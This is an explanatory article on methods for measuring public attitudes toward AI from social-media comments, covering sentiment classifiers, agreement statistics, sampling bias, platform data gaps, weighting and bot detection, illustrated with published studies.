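# Measuring public attitudes toward AI from social-media comments

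## What do researchers do when they read public attitudes toward AI from comments?

To study public attitudes without interviews, researchers collect comments people have already written under videos, posts and news items, use software to sort them by tone and subject, and report the results as findings about what people think. Political scientists began trying this method around 2010, using Twitter to study elections. Since image generators and chatbots reached the general public in 2022, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, using comments from TikTok, YouTube, Reddit, X and Chinese platforms.

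A study of paintings on TikTok is a typical example of the method. Jiajun Wang, Xiangzhe Yuan, Siying Hu and Zhicong Lu circulated it in 2024, and it appeared in 2025 in a proceedings volume of the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research. Painters in many countries had protested in 2022 against the use of their work to train image generators, and Wang and colleagues thought developers might have overlooked how the wider public felt. They asked whether viewers engage with AI-generated paintings as much as with human ones, whether a painting's beauty affects that engagement, and what they could learn from the comments about people's feelings, especially their reasons for disliking AI paintings.

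Wang and colleagues opened a fresh TikTok account and searched for tags such as "Stable Diffusion" and "Midjourney", which are image generators, and "Procreate" and "SAI", which are drawing programs. By 15 November 2023 they had 2,667 posts with an AI label and 1,729 posts of human paintings. All were slideshows that the viewer swipes through, because the researchers wanted reactions to the picture alone, unaffected by a creator's voice or the length of a video. They dropped posts unrelated to painting, posts with fewer than 10,000 views and posts with fewer than five comments, which left 778 AI posts and 935 human ones. They then allowed each creator at most five works and removed posts that repeated a picture. Finally, they scored every painting with a program that predicts how beautiful people will find an image. Keeping only posts with an average score between 4.5 and 6.5 left 207 AI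 posts and 210 human ones.

Viewers engaged with the human paintings about twice as much as with the AI paintings, with 0.198 likes, comments and shares per view against 0.104. The beauty of the paintings made no detectable difference to this gap. The main result was that comments were more positive under human paintings, averaging 0.53 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), against 0.30 under AI paintings. Comments were therefore positive on average under both. Wang and colleagues concluded that people prefer to see human art on social media, then looked for the reasons in the negative comments.

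### The usual sequence of steps

Most studies of this kind follow the same steps in the same order. Researchers first collect comments, and the set they analyse is called the corpus. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used much the same method as Wang and colleagues to study a different question, what Reddit users think of the data centres that the AI boom requires. They found 966 posts in 455 Reddit forums by searching for six phrases, including "data center" and "server farms", and collected 291 more from four forums with matching names. Researchers who collect comments this way assume that the search captures the discussion as a whole, including people who use other words for the topic.

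Researchers then filter the results, since much of what a search brings up is junk. Koyama and colleagues cut posts about video games, short posts that drew little reaction and posts without comments, and kept 798 posts with 102,328 comments. Wang and colleagues removed comments that a detector flagged as written by ChatGPT, comments that only tagged another user, and comments with no likes. Researchers who filter this way assume that the discarded comments were noise, or at least did not lean one way overall.

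Researchers then use a classifier, a program that assigns each comment one of a fixed set of labels. The TikTok study used the labels positive, neutral and negative, which describe sentiment, the general tone of a text. Koyama and colleagues classified posts as in favour of, against or neutral toward data centres. These labels describe stance, a position on a named target. A study that uses sentiment to measure attitudes to AI assumes that a comment in an angry tone comes from somebody who is angry about AI.

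After labelling the comments, researchers usually want to know what the negative commenters object to. Wang and colleagues ran a topic model on the 19,071 negative comments under AI paintings, using non-negative matrix factorisation, and settled on 14 topics. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each group a text contains. Koyama and colleagues found four clusters in the arguments against data centres. The largest, at 42.8%, was about water, power and other scarce resources. Topic modelling relies on the assumption that people who use the same words have the same complaint.

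The model returns lists of words, and a person has to decide what each list means. One list from TikTok contained "theft", "steal", "cheating", "wrong" and "dirty", along with "discord" and "program". Wang and colleagues named it "Perceived Theft of Art" and gave it a share of 7.65%. The name seems reasonable for the list, but anyone who names a list this way assumes that the name fits the comments behind it equally well.

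Papers often generalise to the public in only a sentence or two at the end. Wang and colleagues wrote that TikTok is so large that reactions there reflect, to some extent, a wider social phenomenon, and they suggested that platforms promote AI paintings somewhat less. Koyama and colleagues offer their results to local leaders and developers as a basis for negotiation. In their sample, posts against data centres outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments, but the classifier labelled only the posts, so a comment under a hostile post may well come from a defender of data centres. Generalising from such numbers to the public assumes that people who comment think like people who do not. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) advises against this without calibration or careful caveats, because people who post differ from those who only read,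 and a few frequent posters can dominate what everyone else sees.

### How a classifier works, and how to check one

The oldest classifiers are lists of rules. Ross (2025), in a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, gave the example of a rule that counts any post with "#MAGA" as support for Trump. Such rules take a lot of work to write and maintain, and they miss everybody who puts the same opinion in other words. The alternative is supervised learning, in which people label a set of texts by hand and a program learns from these examples which features go with which label. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, explain one of the simplest versions. It counts how often each word occurs in the positive and negative examples, then gives a new text the label under which its words are most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. Because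 it ignores word order, phrases like "didn't like" need special treatment.

Many current studies start from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned the patterns of one or more languages by predicting words in a very large body of text. Researchers can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples so that it assigns sentiment labels. The TikTok study by Wang and colleagues used a compact multilingual classifier of this type, which they downloaded ready-made. Researchers can instead give a large language model (LLM) plain-language instructions without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. Koyama and colleagues did this with a prompt that leads the model through six steps of reasoning before it names a stance.

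However a classifier was built, the performance figures its makers report are a poor guide to how well it does on another corpus. To measure that, trained readers have to label a sample of the comments without seeing the classifier's answers. These "gold labels" can still be wrong, and they depend heavily on the rules the readers follow. For instance, Koyama and colleagues had two readers with engineering backgrounds who agreed beforehand to label any post reporting the rejection of a data centre as "against", so a person who merely passed on the news was counted as an opponent.

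Suppose a trained reader and a classifier each pick out the negative comments from the same 100 comments on AI paintings. The numbers are made up.

| | Gold label: negative | Gold label: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: negative | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Classifier: not negative | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Precision is the share of cases given a label that truly belong to it. The classifier called 40 comments negative and was right about 24 of them, so its precision is 24/40 = 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. It found 24 of the 30 comments that are really negative, so its recall is 24/30 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the class that the classifier wrongly puts in it, here 16 of 70, or 0.23. "Positive" in "false positive" means "a case of what we are looking for", so a kind comment that the classifier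 marks as negative is a false positive.

Precision changes with how common the class is, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, at least if the comments are of the same sort. If only 10 comments in 100 were negative, the same classifier would find 8 of them and wrongly label about 21 of the other 90 as negative, so its precision would fall from 0.60 to 0.28. Researchers can therefore infer little about a classifier's precision on one corpus from its precision on another. Many papers also report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is closer to the lower of the two, which is 0.69 in the table.

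The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of comments on which classifier and reader agree. In the table it is 78 out of 100. Accuracy can mislead, as Jurafsky and Martin show with the example of a pie company that wants to find the tweets about its pies, of which there are 100 in a million. A program that marks every tweet as "not about pie" has an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give. The reader in the table calls 30% of the comments negative and the classifier 40%. If both handed out their labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on "negative" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of comments and on "not negative" for 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, together 54%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

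kappa = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A classifier that never labels a comment negative would still agree with the reader on 70 comments in 100, but its kappa would be 0. Papers often call values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". That scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who gave no evidence for their cutoffs.

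Kappa can also measure agreement between two human readers. In the study by Koyama and colleagues, two readers labelled the same 300 posts and reached a kappa of 0.786. Koyama and colleagues treated this as a practical ceiling for a program, and the best of the four LLMs they tried reached 83% of it, a kappa of roughly 0.65. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a study of Chinese posts, an LLM's stance labels had an accuracy of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.716. The made-up classifier in the table agrees with its reader almost as often, but its kappa is only 0.52 because more of that agreement would be expected by chance. Random labelling would produce agreement on 54 posts in 100 in the table, compared with about 30 in 100 implied by the Chinese figures.

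Ready-made classifiers can do much worse. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of what people wrote about ChatGPT, tested several off-the-shelf sentiment classifiers, found that none reached an acceptable kappa, and used a GPT model instead. *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (2025) began with posts from X that already had sentiment tags from Sprinklr, a commercial monitoring service. Human coders checked 200 posts and agreed with the Sprinklr tags 27% of the time, less than the one-third expected from random guessing among three labels. They agreed with the open LLM Llama 3 more often, but still only 60% of the time, and the team used it to relabel the whole corpus.

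Wang and colleagues report no gold labels for their TikTok comments. They justify their choice of classifier by noting that it covers twelve languages and has more than seven million downloads, but neither measures how accurately it classifies comments about paintings.

### Why comments, and what a survey offers instead

Most research on attitudes to AI still uses questionnaires. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, and 4.4% (about eleven) used social-media data. The review closed in March 2025, so it leaves out the many comment studies since then.

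Comments appeal to researchers partly because they are cheap. A small team with a scraper can gather in weeks what a polling firm would spend a great deal to collect. Comments also have dates, so a researcher in 2026 can go back and read what people wrote about chatbots each week since 2022, even if nobody surveyed them at the time. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit, the share of negative comments about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. The researchers could also compare sentiment just before and just after each new model came out, which few surveys run often enough to do.

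A large sample also helps, mainly because researchers can divide it into small groups. The Chinese study had 152,485 posts labeled by topic, enough to show that 33.8% of posts about the future of humans and AI were positive, while posts about work, education and regulation were mostly neutral. Commenters also choose what to mention and how to word it. One TikTok user wrote "the way my smile went away when i noticed its AI" under an AI painting, a response that a questionnaire with five boxes to tick would not have produced.

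Survey designers first decide which population they want to describe, say all adults in the United States, and then draw people from it at random. Random selection lets even a small group represent everyone, a standard statistical principle restated in *Why Social Media Data Don’t Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, a blog post from the Norwegian university NTNU. With 1,000 people drawn at random, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the country has five million inhabitants or three hundred million. Many people refuse to take part, so pollsters weight the answers by characteristics such as age and education. They can do this because they know these characteristics for both the respondents and the population. By contrast, the roughly 72,000 comments that Wang and colleagues analysed came from an unknown number of people of unknown age and country,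 and collecting ten times as many would not change that.

In a survey, everyone also answers the same question. Koyama and colleagues cite two polls on data centres whose results look hard to reconcile. In a 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 39% of Americans thought data centres harm the environment and 4% thought they help it. In a poll published in 2025 by Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres, 45% expected a good effect on their community and 19% a bad one. A reader can at least compare the questions, see that one was about the environment and the other about the community, and notice who paid for the second poll. A comment under a TikTok slideshow answers no set question, and its writer may have been reacting to the painting, the caption, the AI label or the comment above.

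## Whose comments end up in the sample?

A person's opinion of AI paintings reaches a dataset only after several steps. The person needs an account on the platform, the platform has to show them a painting, and they have to care enough to comment. Moderators then have to leave the comment up, and the researcher's search has to find it. Some people drop out at each step, and they are rarely a random subset.

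The decision to write can distort the picture a great deal by itself. Suppose 1,000 people see an AI painting and 300 of them dislike it. If 4% of the people who dislike it comment and 1% of the others do, the painting gets 12 hostile comments and 7 others. In general, if a share p of viewers is hostile, and hostile viewers comment at rate a and the others at rate b, then

hostile share of comments = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

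Suppose 30% of viewers are hostile to AI and are four times as likely to comment as other viewers. About 63% of the comments would then be hostile, roughly double the true share of hostile viewers. From the comments alone, a researcher cannot tell whether 63% of viewers were hostile or hostile viewers were just more likely to comment.

### Having an account, seeing the post, writing something

Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) surveyed a random sample of 5,022 US adults. Axios's *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) reported that 84% of them used YouTube, 71% Facebook and 50% Instagram. Reddit was used by 26%, up from 18% four years earlier, and by about half of adults under 30. A study of Reddit comments therefore draws on a quarter of American adults, who tend to be younger. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit's forum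 about the chatbot, adds that Reddit's users are also more often male, white and educated, and calls the forum a "highly-imperfect proxy" for the people who use ChatGPT.

Surveys of adults also leave out teenagers, who use TikTok in large numbers. *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put TikTok second only to YouTube among teenagers in 2024. Some of the comments that Wang and colleagues collected may well come from 14-year-olds.

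Most people with an account write little. When Pew followed a representative sample of American Twitter users in 2021, the most active quarter produced 97% of the tweets. Corpora on a single subject can look more even. The 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, for example, came from 89,346 people, about 1.5 each. But such an average can hide a small group of very active writers who can skew the result. Suppose 50 people write ten comments each about AI and 500 people write one each. If 80% of the frequent commenters and 40% of the others are hostile, then 60% of the comments are hostile but only 44% of the people are. Researchers can avoid this by averaging each person's comments and then averaging over people, or by capping the number of comments per person, as Wang and colleagues capped the number of works per painter.

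Whether someone sees an AI painting on TikTok depends on its recommendation system. According to earlier research reviewed by Jeon and colleagues, a user's location, language, likes and followed accounts influence the feed. One team ran fake accounts and found that swiping a video away or marking it as uninteresting reduced similar recommendations, while watching such videos could bring them back. People who hate AI paintings and swipe past them therefore probably see fewer over time, while those who stop to complain may see more.

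Anger also produces more text. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, studied 26 Reddit communities for teachers and students and found that more negative themes drew more engagement. Threads where both groups wrote, many of them disputes about cheating, had a median of six posts and comments, compared with three where only teachers wrote and two where only students did. Counting comments therefore gives these disputes extra weight. Some people hold back for cultural reasons. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and three colleagues cite research that in countries where people are uncomfortable with uncertainty, they worry more about privacy on social media, and so, the four argue, are less likely to voice strong opinions there.

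Some posted comments never reach the sample. Many studies of Reddit rely on an archive called Pushshift. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that it may lack posts that Reddit flagged as spam, posts that moderators or users deleted before Pushshift copied them, and whole communities that Reddit has quarantined. If moderators of an AI forum delete repetitive complaints, the forum will look calmer in the archive than it was. Researchers also apply their own filters. Wang and colleagues dropped comments without likes, which removes some junk. But likes mostly come from people who agree, and a comment that TikTok shows far down the list has little chance of getting any, so this filter favours whatever view was already common under the painting.

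### What the platforms return

Researchers find posts in two main ways. Some use an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs request data from a platform. Others scrape, using software to copy what the website shows visitors. Several teams tested both methods in 2025 and 2026 and found problems serious enough to matter for almost any study of comments.

The most thorough test of YouTube is Rieder, Padilla and Coromina's *Forgetful by Design?* (2025). From April 2024 they ran the same eleven searches every week for six months, each time asking for all videos since 15 October 2023. For popular subjects such as "Ukraine war", YouTube returned about 450 videos for each of the latest 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for each earlier day. Most if not all of the videos missing from the results were still on the site. The table gives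 their results for "European Parliament election", always for videos from the month before the June 2024 vote.

| Date of search | Videos returned | Of these, with matching keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | 8,354 | 2,105 |
| 15 July 2024 | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| 19 August 2024 | 635 | 500 |
| 28 October 2024 | 610 | 485 |

When a video drops out of the search results, all its comments drop out of the sample, which makes it much harder to study past years through comments. Somebody who searches YouTube today for videos about chatbots since 2022 will get a dense sample of the past three weeks and a thin one of everything earlier. Popular videos drop out too. Of the ten most-watched election videos, nine still came up after five weeks, but later only five did.

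Repeated YouTube searches for videos about past events can also return different results. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, Efstratiou (2025) ran the same queries about six past events, such as the Brexit referendum, every five days for twelve weeks. Efstratiou compared the results using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of videos two sets share divided by the number of distinct videos across both. The lowest values were around 0.3, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 46% of their videos. The differences cannot be due to YouTube's limit on results, because no search came near it. Shorter videos and videos with more likes came up more often.

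Rieder and colleagues suggest collecting early and searching repeatedly. When they searched ten times for "chatgpt" videos from a single day, the total number of videos they found rose from 456 to 773. Efstratiou found that requesting a specific video or channel by its ID is much more reliable than searching. Researchers can therefore start from a list of channels and collect everything on them, although they then have to justify their choice of channels.

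TikTok's official Research API is open to approved researchers in the United States and Europe. It leaves out videos by creators under 18 and all videos from Canada. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, tested it with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories donated by TikTok users. About one in eight was publicly visible on TikTok but unavailable through the API. Some of the missing videos were advertisements or Canadian, and others were missing for no apparent reason. The API returned no videos from some accounts, including that of Lex Fridman, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers.

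Jeon and colleagues compared the Research API with two scrapers, the free Pyktok and the commercial Apify. For the hashtag "vaccine", the API returned about 14,000 videos from the previous four or five months. Apify returned roughly 1,000, spread over more than five years, and these had far more views and likes. The two sets did not share a single video. The researchers also asked each tool for up to 1,000 comments under each video. Where the API and Pyktok covered the same video, about 40% of the comments overlapped, while Apify's comments matched neither. I would not lean on that last result, since

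 the overlap table in the paper disagrees with its text, and under a video with fewer than 1,000 comments every tool should return the same ones. The difference in popularity is more solid. Wang and colleagues searched through TikTok's own interface and kept only posts with at least 10,000 views, so their sample probably resembles Apify's, with popular posts from a long period.

Reddit was once an easy platform to collect data from because anyone could use its API, but it now grants access case by case, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). When *PETLP* (2025) collected posts from 18 news forums in June 2023, the API returned few more than about six months old. Researchers who want older material turn to archives, which also have gaps and can hold several versions of the same post. *Measuring climate backlash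 in Twitter and Reddit archives* (2026) had to pick one version of each post, and it states that its results cover "the supplied archives, not all historical platform activity".

### Comments about something else

Search terms bring in comments that have nothing to do with AI. Yüce and colleagues began with 22.4 million posts and comments and kept the 270,929 that contained "AI", "LLM" or the name of a tool such as ChatGPT. In the forum r/LawSchool, "LLM" often means Master of Laws, a postgraduate degree. More than half the texts in one of their topics were irrelevant for this reason. They had the language model Llama 3.3 check the doubtful cases, and it marked 17,707 texts as irrelevant, 6.5% of those kept.

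People find this judgement hard too. When two readers judged the same 583 texts, one marked 10% as irrelevant and the other 26%, with a kappa of 0.42. Part of the difficulty is that "about AI" has no clear boundary. A student who asks whether a computer science degree is still worth it may or may not be talking about AI, so a researcher has to write a rule for such cases before labelling starts.

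The comments that a search misses are harder to notice. A reply like "mine does this too, it's so lazy" may express a clear opinion about a teacher who uses ChatGPT, but it contains no search term. Estimating recall requires reading a random sample of the rejected texts. Yüce and colleagues rejected about 22.1 million. If one in 200 of these were about AI, the search would have missed about 110,000 relevant texts, and its recall would be about 70%.

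Removing off-topic comments changes the tone of a sample as well as its size. For *Topic and Tone in YouTube Climate Discussions*, Aharonson and Bovan (2026) collected 1.6 million comments from YouTube channels about climate change and found that most were off-topic. The off-topic comments were mostly neutral, while the on-topic ones were more often positive and more often negative. An analyst who skips the filter would therefore conclude that viewers are more indifferent than they are. The same could easily happen with comments on AI videos, where people also tag friends and joke about other things.

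No human reader labelled these comments, however. One program classified them as on-topic or off-topic, and another scored their tone using a list of words. The accuracy figures of about 0.9 that Aharonson and Bovan report show how well a third program reproduced the labels from the first two. The contrast also cannot be very large, because they found neutral to be the rarest label overall. If most comments are off-topic and most of those are neutral, that result is only just possible. A filter can also throw out real opinions. The comment "This is complete nonsense" contains no climate word, but under a climate video it is probably on-topic.

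### When the crowd changes

The people who write relevant comments change from month to month, even if a researcher collects every comment. Rauchfleisch and colleagues focused on this change in their study of ChatGPT's launch. They collected 3,793,601 tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, written by 1,606,270 people from 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023.

After the ready-made sentiment classifiers failed their checks, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, label each tweet as favourable, neutral or unfavourable toward ChatGPT. Three people had first labelled 500 random tweets, with moderate agreement, and the researchers used these to develop the prompt. One of the three then labelled another 500 tweets to check the final result. The model agreed with this person on 87% of them (kappa 0.78). That is good agreement, but it rests on a single reader who needed Google Translate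 for tweets in other languages. About 51% of all tweets were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative.

The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to work out people's jobs from their profile descriptions and their countries from the location field. They used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to look up how much writing, programming and mathematics each job requires. Programmers were the largest group and wrote 14.3% of the tweets. The odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet rose by about 9% for each extra point of mathematical skill, on a scale where jobs in the sample ranged from 0 to 6, and fell by about 10% for each extra point of writing skill. People in programming jobs joined the conversation earlier, and people in writing jobs somewhat later. On 10 December, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and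 art directors responded angrily.

The comparison between countries uses Geert Hofstede's scores for national culture. People in more individualistic countries joined earlier and were more negative. The odds that a tweet is negative rather than neutral are roughly a third higher in a country that scores 50 points higher on Hofstede's 100-point scale for individualism. In an American survey, by contrast, more individualistic people liked AI better. Both results can be true, because a country's score is a poor guide to any one person in it.

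Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the debate became more negative because sceptics joined, while the early users kept their opinions. For example, suppose enthusiasts' tweets average 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and sceptics' tweets average −0.2. As sceptics write a larger share of the tweets, the overall average falls, even if nobody changes their mind.

| | Tweets by enthusiasts (score 0.6) | Tweets by sceptics (score −0.2) | Average score |
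|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 800 | 200 | 0.44 |
| Ninth week | 400 | 600 | 0.12 |

The average falls by 0.32, but it would fall even if everyone had become more positive about AI. With scores of 0.7 and −0.1, the ninth week's average would be 0.22, half the first week's. A newspaper could still report the fall as the public losing faith in AI.

A researcher who can sort people into groups can split such a change into two parts. Call the share of tweets from group g w_g, and the average score of the group s_g. Then

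change in average = Σ (change in w_g) × (mean of s_g over the two periods) + Σ (mean of w_g over the two periods) × (change in s_g)

The first sum is the effect of changes in who comments, and the second is the effect of changes in commenters' opinions. In the table, the first sum is −0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.32, which equals the whole fall, and the second sum is zero.

The evidence from Twitter is weaker than this. Rauchfleisch and colleagues compared the average scores of different users rather than following the same people over time. The average was lower for users who first tweeted about ChatGPT later, by about 0.001 points per day, or about 0.06 points over the nine weeks on a scale two points wide. This fits their account, but people who joined in January also wrote in January, when the news was different, and the early users may have cooled in the same weeks. Comparing the December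 and January tweets of people who posted in both months would test this. The study gives good evidence that latecomers were a little more sceptical, but does not establish that early users' attitudes stayed the same.

The same doubt applies to longer trends. For instance, part of the rise in negative comments about OpenAI on Reddit may come from new users, since the share of American adults who use Reddit grew by almost half between 2021 and 2025.

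### Can weighting repair the sample?

Pollsters have long dealt with lopsided samples by weighting. The simplest version, post-stratification, divides people into groups such as age bands and gives each group its share of the population in place of its share of the sample:

estimate = Σ (N_g / N) × y_g

Here N_g is the number of people in group g in the population, N is the total population size, and y_g is the average answer of sampled people in that group. Suppose 60% of commenters on AI are under 30, but only 20% of adults are. If 30% of the young commenters and 50% of the older ones approve of AI, the raw approval figure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%. The weighted figure is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%.

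Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each older commenter now counts for two people and each young one for a third of a person, so the result depends heavily on the smaller group. For a random sample, the usual measure of this loss is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. For 1,000 commenters it comes to 600, so they give no more precision than 600 people in a sample that needed no weighting.

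Commenters don't fill in a demographic questionnaire, so researchers have to guess which groups they belong to. Rauchfleisch and colleagues used such guesses to compare groups, but not to weight their sample. They identified a country for 45% of users, an occupation for 31%, and both for 19%. The countries matched users' location fields 96% of the time, but only 83% when the researchers read full profiles to check where people were from. Yüce and colleagues had Llama 3.3 classify Reddit users as teachers or students from their posts. It assigned one of the two roles to 75% of users. Its kappa with two human readers was 0.38 and 0.43, compared with 0.60 between the readers.

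Wrong guesses about which group commenters belong to shrink the measured differences that weighting depends on. For example, two groups of equal size in the sample might have approval rates of 30% and 50%. If a program assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the rates appear to be 34% and 46%. The measured gap falls from 20 points to 12, so weighting corrects too little.

Even if every guess about commenters' demographics were correct, the hardest problem would remain. Post-stratification assumes that people who comment have the same attitudes as people of the same age, job and country who do not. In the example of the 1,000 viewers, hostile viewers were four times as likely to comment. If that holds among young and old alike, weighting by age leaves the hostile share at 63%. Weights also cannot represent a group with nobody in the sample, such as people without internet access, or restore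 comments that moderators deleted and APIs never returned. Some accounts are bots rather than members of the public.

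## Can comments by bots and by AI be found and removed?

Researchers who try to remove fake comments often merge two separate problems, finding bots and finding machine-written text. Bots are accounts that post automatically, whatever wrote their text, and researchers look for them in account behaviour, such as how often an account posts and whom it follows. Machine-written text is produced by a language model, whoever posts it, and researchers look for it in the wording. In their study of paintings on TikTok, Wang and colleagues wanted to remove comments generated by bots, but used a program that estimates whether ChatGPT wrote a text. Such a program can miss a bot that posts the same human-written advertisement on a thousand videos. It can also flag a painter who wrote a complaint in Portuguese and had ChatGPT translate it.

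| | A person wrote the text | A language model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| **A person posts it** | Ordinary comments, but also hand-typed spam and paid praise | Comments that someone polished or translated with ChatGPT |
| **A program posts it** | An advertisement copied under hundreds of videos | An invented fan of AI art |

Neither kind of detection shows whether a comment expresses its author's own view of AI, which is what matters in a study of attitudes. If a company pays people to praise its image generator, the accounts and the wording are human, but the opinions are bought. The painter with the translated complaint, by contrast, holds a real opinion. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, note that an LLM may write a whole text, rephrase a non-native speaker's draft or just correct the grammar, and that detectors cannot yet reliably tell these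 uses apart. A researcher therefore has to decide which of these uses to exclude before running any filter.

### How a program scores an account

The best-known bot detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter. It gathered more than 1,000 features of an account, including its age, how often it tweeted, how many followers its contacts had, and the grammar and tone of its tweets. It fed these into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as "Is the account less than a month old?", that ends by classifying the account as a bot or a human. Each tree learns its questions from a different random part of a collection of labelled accounts. The forest combines the trees' answers into a score, which Botometer rescales to run from 0 to 1. Researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.5, and count every account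 above it as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Just under half were easy for a person to judge: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots that mostly identified themselves openly as bots. The others came from a collection of humans and bots that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand and used to train it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected scores daily for three months in 2019. They then adjusted the mix to 15% bots, to match an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a strict threshold of 0.76. Only 59% of the accounts above the threshold were bots, and Botometer found only 20% of the bots. When the humans were all German politicians, those figures fell to 24% and 10%.

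The scores also changed over time. About 27% of the self-declared bots and other new bots in the test scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others. Two teams could therefore run the same study a week apart and remove different accounts.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, made the more basic objection that a researcher can't set a sensible threshold without knowing roughly how common bots are, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. The rarer bots are, the stronger the evidence needed to classify an account as a bot. Among the followers of German political parties, a threshold of 0.76 counted 52% as bots, and a threshold of 0.5 counted 67%. An earlier study that used 0.76 had put the share at 9.9%.

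Gallwitz and Kreil then took 109 accounts at regular intervals from the list of flagged party followers, checked them by hand and found no bots. If these accounts are typical, bots are unlikely to make up more than about 3% of the flagged accounts. They also checked accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 they could still inspect, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless.

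This work covers only flagged accounts, so it does not show how many bots Botometer missed. In a separate test, Botometer missed 61% of the accounts listed on Botwiki, a directory of Twitter bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also tested it on known humans. In April 2018 it flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged only 0.4%, possibly because its makers had added these accounts to the training data.

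More than a fifth of the party followers wrongly flagged as bots had tweeted only once, and long inactivity also seemed to raise their bot scores. Heavy users already dominate most samples in opinion research, so a filter that removes people who rarely post makes the sample even less like the public.

### Why good test results did not carry over

Botometer and its rivals did very well in published tests. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) showed why those tests were too easy. On one widely used collection of accounts, checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an older project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so they had all written about earthquakes. A complex classifier trained on this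 collection can rely on the same difference without anybody noticing.

Hays and colleagues then trained a random forest on nine of ten collections and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each collection in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans labeled correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. For six of the ten collections, the result was between 0.52 and 0.57. It was best, at about 0.8, for collections that shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research groups. The forest used only a few simple counts, such as followers and tweets, so a program that used more information might do somewhat better.

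Two tools can also report the same share of bots while disagreeing about which accounts they are. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, a 2022 study of tweets about the war, Botometer classified 25.3% of accounts as bots, and another program, Bot Sentinel, flagged 26.5%. The study's team took this as support for their estimate. But the two programs agreed on only 61.9% of the 2,661 accounts that both had scored. If the two shares describe these same accounts, chance alone would produce agreement on

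0.253 × 0.265 + 0.747 × 0.735 = 61.6%

of them, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.01. Part of the explanation may be that Bot Sentinel looks for badly behaved accounts in general, human ones included.

### Simple rules that still work

Botometer depended on open access to Twitter's data, and X ended free access to its API in 2023. Most studies of comments now have much less data. A scraper typically returns the text of a comment, a username, a time and the number of likes, but not whom the account follows or what else it has posted. Researchers can still apply a few simple rules, which are easier to explain and check than a forest of decision trees.

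One rule is to remove duplicates, so that a sentence one account posts under forty videos is counted once. Duplicates from different accounts need more care, because hundreds of people may independently write "so pretty". Even long identical texts can come from real people. In December 2022, many painters posted images with the same slogan against AI-generated pictures, and a rule that kept one copy would have counted their protest as a single post. It seems reasonable to delete repeated texts from different accounts only if they contain a link or an offer to sell something, and to count the others separately.

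Researchers can also remove known bots by filtering out a list of account names. On Reddit, AutoModerator posts forum rules under its own name, and many other bots end their comments by stating that they are bots. Filtering by name takes little effort, but it misses bots that pretend to be human. Limiting the number of comments counted per account helps with those, since a hidden bot that posts 500 times then counts no more than a talkative person.

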